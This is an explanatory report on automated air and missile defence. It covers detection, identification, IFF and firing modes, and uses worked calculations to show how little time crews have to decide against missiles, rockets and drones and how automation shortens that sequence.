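# Speed and accuracy in automated air and missile defence: when machines should fire faster than people can judge

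## From detection to firing: the steps, the controls and the two kinds of error

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, missiles, drones, rockets and shells in flight and destroying them before they reach their targets. Warships and ground units use radars to find these objects, computers to track them, and missiles or guns to shoot them down. Computers took over much of this work in the 1980s. The U.S. Navy first deployed Aegis, the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers, in 1983. The U.S. Army described Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, in a 1987 manual as its first fully automated, software-driven air defence weapon. Patriot can be set to fire without waiting for a person to approve the shot. Such settings exist because some attacks leave a crew only seconds to respond, but the machine may fire at the wrong object.

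### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at one particular object. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a training text for U.S. Navy sailors, describes an imaginary engagement from the first alarm. A guided missile cruiser is stationed with its battle group about 300 nautical miles off a country that has threatened its neighbours. At two in the morning, the tactical action officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons in the captain's absence, is on watch in the combat information centre.

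Detection needs only some energy from the object, such as a radar echo or a radio emission. On the cruiser, a passive receiver picks up a radar signal from the direction of the hostile coast, compares it with stored signals and sounds an alarm. The receiver gives a direction but no distance. Moments later the long-range search radar registers a faint echo at the limit of its range, and the two readings together fix a position. So far equipment has done all the work, and it has found only an object of possible interest.

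As the contact closes, another radar repeatedly measures its bearing, distance and height. Successive positions give its course and speed, and the running record of all this is called the track. On an Aegis ship, computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file, as Watermolen explains in *The shield of the fleet* (2025). Every later step uses the track, so an error in it carries through to all of them.

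Classification determines what kind of object the track is from its speed, height, the character of the echo and any emissions. In the Navy's example, the signal matches the radar of an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence lists a related task, discrimination, which separates real objects from decoys.

Identification determines whether the object is friendly, neutral or hostile. Its type alone may not settle this, since both sides can fly the same aircraft. American joint doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), accepts several kinds of positive evidence, including point of origin, visual recognition, characteristic emissions and a coded radio reply. A crew with none of these may fall back on procedure, presuming that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed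 routes and heights, and possibly that it is hostile if it strays. Software, an operator or a distant headquarters can make the identification. In the early 1990s Patriot batteries could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile. They depended on higher headquarters for the answer, and a large battle could saturate the data links that carried it, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the U.S. Congress.

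Before firing on an object labelled hostile, someone or something must work out what it threatens and when it will arrive, and then choose a weapon that can reach it in time. Someone must also have the authority to shoot under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may open fire. On the cruiser, the decisive evidence comes as the aircraft nears its missile range. Its radar stops sweeping and locks on to a single target, which usually means the aircraft is about to launch a missile. The officer concludes that the pilot means to attack, selects a surface-to-air missile and informs the commander of the group's air defence.

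Launch and interception are again mostly machine work. The fire control computer uses the target's course and speed to predict where missile and aircraft can meet, and reports that the weapon has locked on. The officer authorises release. The ship's radar then follows the aircraft until it falls into the sea, so that the crew can judge whether to fire again. The Army calls this last step assessment. If there is enough time for it, a crew can fire once, check the result and fire a second missile only if the first has failed. Otherwise, the crew fires two missiles almost together and accepts that one may be wasted.

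On land the sequence is much the same, though some steps have different names. Lecture slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) divide the crew's work between a tactical control officer, who identifies the track and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant, who helps with track information and fires the missile. Joint doctrine separates the authority to identify a track, to prepare a weapon against it and to fire, and a commander may delegate some of these powers to the crew and keep others. The Army's manual advocates delegating the authority to fire to the lowest possible level, because each call up the chain of command takes time.

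The officer in the Navy's example has minutes to act and some time to think, but a missile first detected at close range allows neither. Every step from tracking to launch has to fit within the time budget, which is the seconds between first detection and the last moment when firing can still stop the object. This budget depends on how far away the sensors detect the object, how fast it flies and how long the interceptor needs to reach it.

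### Why silence proves little

IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a radio question and answer. An interrogator on the ship or battery sends a coded question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The interrogator points where the radar points, so the operator can match the answer to a particular track. In the Mark XII system, which *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* covers in detail, the question is sent at 1.03 gigahertz and the reply at 1.09. The simpler questions are pairs of pulses, each identified by the gap between its two pulses. Civil airliners answer one of these with a four-digit code, as they do for air traffic control.

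Anyone can imitate a simple exchange, so the military version adds encryption. In Mode 4, up to 32 data pulses let the transponder check that the question comes from a friendly interrogator, and it does not reply if the check fails. Asia Times reported that its successor, Mode 5, changes codes every few seconds, while Mode 4 changed them once a day. The Pentagon set June 2020 as the date for conversion to Mode 5. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists Mode 5 as one component of the identification process on Patriot and Aegis ships.

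A valid encrypted reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because friendly aircraft may fail to reply for many reasons. A transponder can break down or carry the wrong code, or an enemy can jam the exchange. Some pilots also switch the equipment off. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that any question, even a friendly one, would make the transponder reveal them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that many small friendly drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to hostile ones.

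The shoulder-fired Stinger missile has this limit built in. According to the U.S. Army's *Short Range Air Defense*, its interrogator produces one tone for a friendly aircraft and another for an unknown one, but has no tone for a hostile one. A wrong code and no reply both produce the "unknown" tone, after which the gunner must identify the target by other means before firing.

How much weight a missing reply should carry also depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft. If friendly aircraft greatly outnumber hostile ones, even a small share of faulty transponders can mean that most aircraft that fail to reply are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that in wars where the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random would probably be friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify a shot.

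Positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile has to come from other sources, which also have gaps. The crew of a surveillance aircraft may see a plane take off from an enemy airfield, then lose it behind a mountain and be unable to tell whether the next echo is the same plane. Some radars can recognise a type of jet engine from how its spinning blades alter the echo, but different types of aircraft can use the same engine. Opposing sides may also fly the same type of aircraft, as the Iraqi and French air forces did with some French-built planes in the 1991 Gulf War.

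### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The two modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement but fires only if somebody approves it. In automatic mode, it fires unless somebody stops it in time. Writers often describe the operator as "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. Patriot offers both modes. In 2017, John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with the system in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS, a Washington research institute, that semi-automatic Patriot was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk, but that automatic mode was a significant jump.

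Patriot has automatic and manual settings for identification, separate from those for firing, so an operator in semi-automatic mode may be approving a shot at a track that software has already labelled hostile. In that case, the operator can veto the launch but has not judged the evidence for the label. Aegis ships can also identify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend no blanket rule on automatic identification. They write that it saves work and time in a crowded sky, but that it can lead to fire on friends and civilians or protect an enemy aircraft by mistake.

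The wider debate about autonomous weapons uses different and inconsistent terms for these arrangements. The Pentagon's definition, as quoted by Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Automatic mode fits that definition even with an attentive crew at the console. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons as a matter of degree. It classes Phalanx, the U.S. Navy's radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, and Israel's Iron Dome as fully autonomous because people may be able to intervene but cannot keep pace with the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises officials and commentators for routinely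 conflating such categories. Asking what happens if the operator does nothing avoids most of this dispute, but the power to stop a shot is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it before launch.

American policy exempts operator-supervised systems that protect installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. A saturation attack sends more threats at once than the defence can process or engage one by one. The exemption covers materiel targets, meaning objects and not people. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), exempt systems, like other autonomous weapons, must still break off an engagement or ask the operator before continuing if they cannot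 complete it within the time and area their commander intended.

### False engagements and missed threats

A defence can make two kinds of error. A false engagement is a shot at a friendly, civilian or non-existent object, as when Patriot batteries brought down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. A missed threat is a hostile object that the defence does not engage, or engages too late to stop.

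Suppose twenty aircraft approach a ship and four of them are hostile. None of the four answers IFF. Of the sixteen friendly aircraft, fourteen answer and two have broken transponders. Three of the hostile aircraft are using a radar that only the enemy has, and the fourth has its radar off. If the ship fires at every aircraft that does not answer, it hits all four hostile aircraft and two friendly ones. If it fires only at aircraft that do not answer and are also using the enemy radar, it spares both friendly aircraft but lets one hostile aircraft through.

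On this evidence, the last attacker and the two friendly aircraft with broken transponders look exactly alike, so under any rule the ship can only fire at all three or at none. A badly designed rule can sometimes be changed to reduce both kinds of error, but once a rule makes full use of the evidence, fewer false engagements mean more missed threats. Telling the three aircraft apart requires new evidence, such as a camera image, a report from another ship or another half minute of flight path, most of which takes time to collect.

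Which error to prefer depends on how much harm each would do. The Office of Technology Assessment compared two American practices in *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993). An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target, and one attacker that gets through may disable it, so in wartime the Navy presumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. Fighters that defend a wide area with several layers of defence behind them presume the reverse, since a later layer can still catch an intruder they let pass. Shooting down a friend does equal harm in both cases, but holding fire against an enemy risks more harm when defending a carrier.

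Commanders can push either preference too far. During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were under permanent orders to hold fire against aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft, although many strayed into their zones, but they contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft. The coalition could accept this while it dominated the air. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that a commander facing a mass of simultaneous attacks, possibly with nuclear, biological or chemical warheads, may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to keep even a single "leaker" from getting through. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the general relation as a curve in which tighter precautions against friendly fire reduce losses to one's own weapons but increase losses to the enemy, so total losses are lowest somewhere between the extremes.

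Hesitation leads to missed threats in semi-automatic mode and to firing at the wrong targets in automatic mode. When a crew has less time to decide, hesitation does more harm and good evidence is harder to get. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that in air defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often. A crew with a Vulcan gun could not engage a jet until it was almost overhead, and by then the crew had little choice but to shoot or be hit.

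Taking time to judge can prevent a false engagement, but it can also cause a missed threat. Which is more likely depends on the attack, the traffic and the value of what is being defended. The question is how many of the available seconds to give to judgement, and whether that judgement should come from the operator at the console, the commander who chose the mode hours earlier, or the engineers who wrote the rules long before the object appeared.

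## How many seconds a defender has

Only part of the time between detecting an object and being hit by it is available for judgement. The interceptor needs time to fly out, and the equipment needs time to form a track, calculate an aiming point and ready the weapon. The crew gets what remains:

time left for deciding = (detection range − interception range) ÷ target speed − interceptor flight time − machine delay

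Without the last term, the formula gives the time budget. Subtracting the machine delay leaves what the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calls decision time, the seconds after the first estimate of a missile's path in which people can check whether the detection is real, what kind of missile it is and where it is going. The formula assumes the object flies straight at the defender at a constant speed. It also adds the delays as if they came one after another, although a crew can start thinking while the radar is still refining the track.

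### A missile just above the waves

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The radar can first detect it at the radar horizon, which is about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height) kilometres away, with both heights in metres.

The 4.12 comes from geometry. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the line that just touches the surface is about √(2Rh) long. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little farther, and engineers allow for this by using a radius four-thirds of the Earth's 6,371 km. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* calculates a radar horizon of 31.8 km for an antenna at 30 metres and a missile at 5 metres.

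In this hypothetical example, a ship's antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile is 5 metres above it, which puts the horizon at 27.6 km. The ship has to stop the missile at least 2 km away, its interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and the machine delay is 10 seconds.

A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres per second, takes about 85 seconds to get from the horizon to the 2 km point. The interceptor needs 2 seconds to reach that point and the machines need 10, so the crew has about 73 seconds to decide. A supersonic missile at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in 28 seconds, which leaves the crew about 16. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by more than three-quarters because the interceptor and the machines still need 12 seconds.

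Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles* (2014), an article on an enthusiasts' site, gives a total reaction time of 60 to 120 seconds for a subsonic sea-skimmer and 20 to 40 seconds for a supersonic one. The example's time budgets, 83 and 26 seconds before the machine delay, fall within those ranges.

Interception at 2 km is late, but ships sometimes shoot missiles down even closer. In early 2024 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, were attacking merchant ships. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the reporter describes how a U.S. destroyer used its last-ditch gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away. Crews would rather intercept missiles farther out, and Ousborne (1993) warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* that debris from a very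 close interception can still hit the ship. But moving the interception out to 10 km in the example reduces the decision time for the subsonic missile to 38 seconds. Against the supersonic missile, even a system that fired without asking anyone would be more than a second too late.

Detection at the horizon is also the best case. Ousborne, in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, pointed out that echoes from nearby land and the small radar signature of modern missiles can delay detection. If the radar in the example first picks up the missile at 15 km, the crew has 31 seconds against the subsonic missile and 2 against the supersonic one. At 13 km, the supersonic missile leaves no time to decide. According to RF Essentials, some atmospheric conditions shorten the radar horizon and others extend it. If the air did not bend radar waves, the horizon in the example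 would shrink to about 24 km, and the crew facing the supersonic missile would lose 4 of its 16 seconds.

An extra kilometre of detection range gains 3.3 seconds against the subsonic missile but only 1.1 against the supersonic one. Taking 5 seconds off the machine delay gains 5 seconds against both. The ship would have to raise its antenna from 20 metres to about 31 to gain as much against the supersonic missile through earlier detection. Automation therefore becomes more useful relative to better detection as missiles get faster. Ousborne wanted both, along with faster interceptors, and argued that improving any one element alone would not be enough.

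Low-flying cruise missiles pose a similar problem over land. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021) examined how the United States might defend its own territory against them. The defence would also have to confirm that a target was a threat before firing, because so many civilian aircraft use American airspace. The office concluded that any delay in identifying targets would seriously weaken the defence, and that even advanced command systems might struggle to respond in time.

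### Rockets, mortar rounds, ballistic missiles and drones

Armoured vehicles have the shortest time budgets. Some carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming anti-tank rocket and destroys it just before it hits. Below the Turret Ring's *Hardkill APS overview* (2017) explains that the system's reaction time determines its minimum defeat distance, the shortest firing range at which it can still stop a rocket. Breaking Defense reported that one such system, Iron Curtain, does 50,000 calculations in a third of a second. If its entire reaction took that long, the minimum defeat distance for a rocket flying at an illustrative 250 metres per second would be about 83 metres. If a crew member took another second to approve the shot, the distance would increase to more than 330 metres. In practice, the crew's only useful decision is whether to switch the system on beforehand.

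A mortar round is slower and stays in the air longer. Suppose, again for illustration, that it leaves the barrel at 200 metres per second at an angle of 60 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, it flies for about 35 seconds and lands 3.5 km away. Radar detects it after 5 seconds, and the machines take another 5. A gun has to hit it 8 seconds before impact, with shells that take 1.5 seconds to reach it. That leaves the crew about 16 seconds, the same as against the supersonic missile, because the slower round starts from much closer.

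Ballistic missiles come from much farther away but travel very fast. The Houthis have fired them at ships in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told *60 Minutes* that such a missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour and that a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, gave the same figure and said that the ship detects these missiles one to two minutes out. At that speed, this is a distance of about 80 to 160 km. The captain therefore has at most a quarter of the warning time to decide, presumably because tracking, other machine work and the interceptor's flight take up the rest.

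Intercontinental ballistic missiles can give a defender far more time or far less, depending on the phase of flight in which the defence tries to stop them. According to the American Physical Society, a missile launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines burn for three to five minutes in the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase before it re-enters the atmosphere. The final fall lasts about 30 seconds, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a seminar by the physicist who chaired the society's study.

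There is time to consult people during midcourse defence, but the extra minutes may not bring better evidence. The warhead can travel among decoys and debris that look like it. The infrared sensors on the current American interceptor detect these objects as points of light only about a minute before impact, and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. An officer can have many minutes to authorise the launch, but a computer on the interceptor makes the final selection of which object to hit.

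Stopping the missile in its boost phase avoids that problem, because it has not yet released its warhead or decoys, but leaves the defender little time. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. The American Physical Society estimates that sensors would detect it 30 seconds after launch and that the defence would need another 15 seconds to calculate where to aim. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor would have to hit the missile within 145 seconds of launch. That leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight if no time is spent deciding whether to fire.

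The study also calculated how a pause would affect the number of interceptors needed in orbit. Each one circles the Earth, so the defence needs enough to keep at least one within reach of the launch site at all times. The calculation left out the defence of Alaska and some northern cities, which allows interception as late as 165 seconds after launch and gives the interceptor 120 seconds of flight. If people take 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor loses a quarter of its flight time and can cover only about half the area. A defence against a single Hwasong-18 would then need at least 3,600 interceptors instead of 1,600.

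The older, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the same 30 seconds raises the requirement only from 400 interceptors to 500. That is an increase of 25 per cent, compared with 125 per cent for the fast-burning missile. An opponent can also shorten the burn. Lamb's conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) estimates that a defence using the space-based interceptors called for in a U.S. executive order would need 4,000 of them against one solid-fuel missile if it allowed 30 seconds for assessment. It warns that such short decision times increase the risk of firing by mistake. That could have serious consequences, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often have to fly over China, and those that missed would come down there or in Russia.

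Even a slow drone can leave the crew little time to decide if the radar detects it late. If the other values are the same as for the sea-skimming missile, a drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears on radar at 15 km leaves 248 seconds. If the drone is small and the radar detects it only at 5 km, the crew has 48 seconds.

The table puts these cases side by side. Warning runs from detection to impact unless the entry gives another end point.

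| Threat | Warning | Left for deciding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank rocket fired from 100 m | 0.4 s | None | Illustrative |
| Mortar round fired from 3.5 km | 30 s | 16 s | Illustrative |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 20–40 s | 16 s | Warning from Defencyclopedia; decision time from the example |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 60–120 s | 73 s | Warning from Defencyclopedia; decision time from the example |
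| Anti-ship ballistic missile | 60–120 s | 9–15 s | Officers quoted by Rev |
| Hwasong-18 in boost phase | 115 s to last useful interception | None, unless the defence buys more interceptors | American Physical Society |
| Slow drone detected at 15 km | 300 s | 248 s | Illustrative |

Warning time alone is a poor guide to how long a crew has to decide. The subsonic missile and the anti-ship ballistic missile both give one to two minutes of warning, but the subsonic missile leaves the crew several times as long to decide.

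### Many targets and second shots

All these figures are for one object at a time. Suppose that twenty of the slow drones appear together at 15 km and that an operator needs 15 seconds to examine each one. Examining all twenty would take 300 seconds, but the operator has only 248, or about 12 seconds per drone. The drones saturate the operator, who has time to examine sixteen of them. The last four pass the point of decision before anyone has judged them.

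If the drones arrive one after another, the interval between them matters more than their number. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each can keep up indefinitely with a drone every 20 seconds. If one arrives every 10 seconds, each waits 5 seconds longer than the one before, and the decision on the 48th comes too late. The crew may hardly notice the problem until the delay has almost used up the available time.

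A second operator would halve each operator's work. Approving all twenty drones as a group would reduce it further, but the operator would then be judging the group rather than each drone. Neither change makes the weapons faster. A gun with a range of 2 km has 40 seconds to fire at drones approaching at 50 metres per second. If it needs 5 seconds for each drone, it can stop only eight of the twenty, even if automatic mode removes all delay at the console.

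Missile defences have a similar limit. Some interceptors home on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship has to point at the target for the last part of the flight, so the number of beams limits how many targets the ship can engage at once. Ousborne noted that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships had few of these fire control channels. French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could adjust their speed or route to arrive at almost the same time. An attacker can overload a ship without sending very many such missiles.

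Checking whether the first interceptor has hit before firing a second also takes time, because the first interception has to happen farther out. To meet the supersonic sea-skimming missile at 2 km, the second interceptor has to leave the ship when the missile is 4 km away. If the check takes 5 seconds, the first interception has to happen at 8.5 km. The first interceptor needs more than 9 seconds to get there, so the time left for the original decision falls from 16 seconds to about 2. Against the subsonic missile, the same precaution takes only about 10 of the 73 seconds.

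So a crew facing the supersonic missile can take time to judge it or keep time for a second attempt, but can hardly do both. Firing two interceptors together avoids waiting to see whether the first one hits. If each has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and their failures are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one hits. But firing in pairs may leave the crew without interceptors in a large attack. The American Physical Society adds that extra interceptors do not help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a design flaw or a decoy.

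More time also does little to help a defender take a second shot if nobody can tell whether the first one worked. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which is meant to protect the United States from intercontinental missiles, has many minutes to act. But the American Physical Society found that the system had never been tested in firing, checking the result and firing again, and did not appear to have sensors that could reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead, so the system's 44 interceptors are enough for about ten objects.

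### Deadlines the attacker sets and deadlines the user chooses

In all these cases, the attacker sets the deadline, and a defender who takes too long gets hit. The defender can influence how much of that time is available for judgement, mainly by buying equipment and assigning staff long before the attack. A higher antenna, another operator or 2,000 more interceptors in orbit can each add seconds.

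Planned strikes allow more time than air defence does, because a bridge or headquarters building that an air force intends to bomb tomorrow will usually still be there the day after. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describe deliberate targeting as work that often begins days or weeks before the strike. Staff find the target, assess the risk to civilians and choose a weapon, and someone with the necessary authority approves the attack. If the evidence is poor, they can usually wait for more.

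Software has greatly increased the pace of this work. The United States and NATO use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine data from many sources and to manage and partly automate the steps of targeting. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one strike every 48 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, using data accumulated over decades, so the average is not the time anyone had to decide on a strike.

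For planned strikes, the average time available to judge a target depends on the number of reviewers, their hours and the number of targets. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If 100 people each spent 12 hours a day checking them, each target would get 24 minutes of one person's attention. With ten people, it would get 2.4 minutes. A commander can change all three numbers. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, proposes raising capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. If their working hours stayed the same, each target would get less than a tenth of the human attention it gets now.

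Talbert (2026), a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, writes in *The Triage Trap* that operators of Lavender, an AI-assisted targeting system of the Israeli military, reportedly spent little time reviewing the targets it proposed. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and does not base the argument on it. If the reports are accurate, the reviews were short because of workload and procedure, which the military could have changed, whereas a crew facing a supersonic missile cannot extend the time it has.

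Even so, there is a serious argument for hurrying, because an enemy can use the time that a slow process gives it to move, hide or strike first. Some practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that legal and ethical checks put their own side at risk against opponents who ignore such rules. The British project for a Digital Targeting Web goes further. Tollast and colleagues quote one of its principles, that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They reply that this is a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for, since a check is an extra step and takes time even when a machine does part of it. They also acknowledge that there is little public data on whether the checks in recent campaigns were sufficient. The case for a faster process therefore depends on a judgement about the whole campaign, which a commander can make differently for different kinds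 of target.

Talbert would make this distinction explicit. One proposed safeguard is that whoever authorises a strike should first state in a sentence why the target qualifies. If that took 15 seconds, it would hardly delay a strike planned the day before, but it would use up almost all the time the crew has against the supersonic missile in the example. Talbert accepts that such safeguards may be impractical or even harmful when defenders have only seconds to act.

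Strikes on fleeting targets are the exception, because the enemy sets a real deadline. Tollast and colleagues call targets time-sensitive when they are open to attack only briefly, so that a force has to give them priority or accept more risk. A truck that launches a missile and drives away is one example. Tollast and colleagues describe how a drone might investigate something a satellite has detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, completing the whole sequence in seconds with no person involved.

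Even then, the attacker can often gain time by keeping a drone overhead to watch the truck while people check what it is. If the truck escapes, the force loses an opportunity that may not come back. That loss can be serious, but it is usually smaller and less certain than the loss of a ship. The difference disappears when the truck is about to launch, because waiting may then leave the force only a few seconds to stop the missile in the air.

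## How automation shortens each step

In the examples above, the machines took 10 seconds and the crew had the remaining time. Designers can change that split, because software can take over almost every step between the first echo and the launch. The time saved depends on which steps it takes over. Pressing a button takes a person a fraction of a second, but working out what a track is and whether anyone may shoot at it can take far longer.

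### How fast people react

Simple reaction time is the shortest time a person needs to respond to a signal. Francis Galton measured it in the nineteenth century and reported times below 190 milliseconds in young people. More recent studies have found slower responses, partly because the computers used in the tests add delays, according to Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, correct Galton's average to 208.5 milliseconds because he kept the fastest of three attempts, but still conclude that people have become slower. The correction hardly matters for air defence, since a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers about 17 metres in the added time.

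The variation in reaction times between people and occasions matters more. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, a study of reaction times in different body positions, cites published averages from 200 to 600 milliseconds. The same missile travels 540 metres in 600 milliseconds. Some individual responses are much slower than average, sometimes because of distraction, fatigue or a lapse of attention.

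An operator usually has to choose between responses as well. Hick's law describes how the average reaction time grows with the number of options:

T = T₀ + a log₂ N

Here N is the number of equally likely options, T₀ is the time taken by steps that do not depend on N, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger, and a is the time added by each doubling of the options. The logarithm comes from information theory, where singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N yes-or-no questions. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives this formula as the more recent form of the law. Hick's original version was T = a log(N + 1), in which the extra 1 stands for the possibility that no signal appears.

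The data behind the law date back to 1885, according to *Information Theory and Cognition*. The German philosopher Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and raise the finger that matched the numeral shown. Arabic numerals from 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand, and Roman numerals for those of the left.

With illustrative values of 0.2 seconds for T₀ and 0.15 for a, choosing between two options takes 0.35 seconds and choosing among sixteen takes 0.8 seconds. Practice can reduce even this small difference. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of options did not affect how long well-trained subjects took to choose.

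A drilled operator can therefore respond to a clear signal in less than a second. Merkel's subjects knew the right answer as soon as they saw the numeral, but an officer looking at an unidentified track may have to compare several displays, wait for another radar reading or ask someone before knowing how to respond. Speaking alone takes seconds. *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (Hew, 2017), a study for Australia's defence research agency, describes an artillery observer who needs that long to send a correction as short as "Drop 200". Laboratory reaction times are a lower limit for the crew's delay, and most of the time that automation saves comes from removing the reading, comparing and asking that come before pressing the button.

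### Tracking, classifying and choosing a weapon

An operator who tracks by hand has to notice an echo, mark it, find it again on the next sweep of the radar and work out its course. Software does this for every echo on every sweep, even when there are twenty tracks to update. But the radar's sweep rate limits how quickly the software can work out a course. If the antenna turns once a second, collecting three successive positions takes at least two seconds.

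Classification software is either rule-based or learned. Engineers write the rules for a rule-based classifier, for example that an object below a certain height and above a certain speed is a cruise missile. A learned classifier is trained on labelled examples, such as thousands of radar echoes from known drones and birds, and may fail on objects unlike those examples. Either kind can classify an object within a fraction of a second once it has the measurements. But if only a turn towards the ship distinguishes an attacker from a passing aircraft, neither kind can identify the attacker before it turns.

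Ranking the threats is simple arithmetic that has to be repeated constantly. A drone 5 km away and approaching at 50 metres per second is 100 seconds from the ship. A missile 20 km away and approaching at 900 metres per second is about 22 seconds away, so it comes first despite being four times as far. An operator can work this out for two objects, but a computer can do it for every track at every update.

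Assigning weapons is harder, because the best choice for one target can spoil the choice for another. Suppose a northern launcher can reach missiles A and B, but a southern launcher can reach only A. If the northern launcher fires at A because A is closer, nothing is left to stop B. A person can see this mistake with two launchers, but ten interceptors and ten missiles can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. Software can search for a good pairing without trying them all.

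Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) explain in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that a laser has to stay on one target for several seconds and cannot switch until it has finished. Their example is FIREFLY, a counter-drone laser whose published specification covers what it can detect, track and defeat, but not which drone it should engage first. Other software has to make that choice, and a poor choice can waste the seconds that a fast sensor has saved.

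### Phalanx and Goalkeeper

Phalanx, a last-resort defensive gun that entered service with the U.S. Navy in 1980, can carry out the entire sequence by itself. A single mount holds two radar antennas, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, and needs little from the ship except electricity, cooling water and a compass heading.

The Phalanx search antenna measures each object's direction, distance, speed, heading and height. The computer discards objects that are moving away and checks whether the others are heading for the ship or could still turn to hit it. It also discards anything outside a speed range that the operator can adjust. Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly aircraft that meets these conditions counts as a target.

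At about 8 km, the mount turns towards the target and hands it over to the second antenna, which is more precise but covers a much smaller area. The computer waits for what it calculates to be the best chance of a hit and, at about 2 km, either fires or recommends firing, depending on the setting. Current versions fire 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer adjusts the aim of the rounds until they meet the target.

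These distances can be used to estimate how much closer a missile gets while an operator approves firing. A missile at 300 metres per second takes 20 seconds to fly from 8 km to 2 km, during which an operator can study it, and almost 7 more seconds to reach the ship. At 900 metres per second, these times fall to 6.7 and 2.2 seconds. If the operator waits for the recommendation and takes 2 seconds to approve it, the subsonic missile is still 1.4 km away when the gun fires, but the supersonic one is only 200 metres away. Against the faster missile, approval helps only if the operator gives it before the recommendation appears, which comes close to automatic mode.

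Goalkeeper, a Dutch system that appeared in 1979, works much like Phalanx but has a larger, 30 mm gun and uses IFF to rule out friendly aircraft. Its search radar turns once a second, has a range of about 30 km and can handle up to 18 targets. A second radar tracks the most urgent target on two frequency bands, which helps distinguish a low-flying missile from echoes off the sea. After destroying a target, the system moves to the next without an order.

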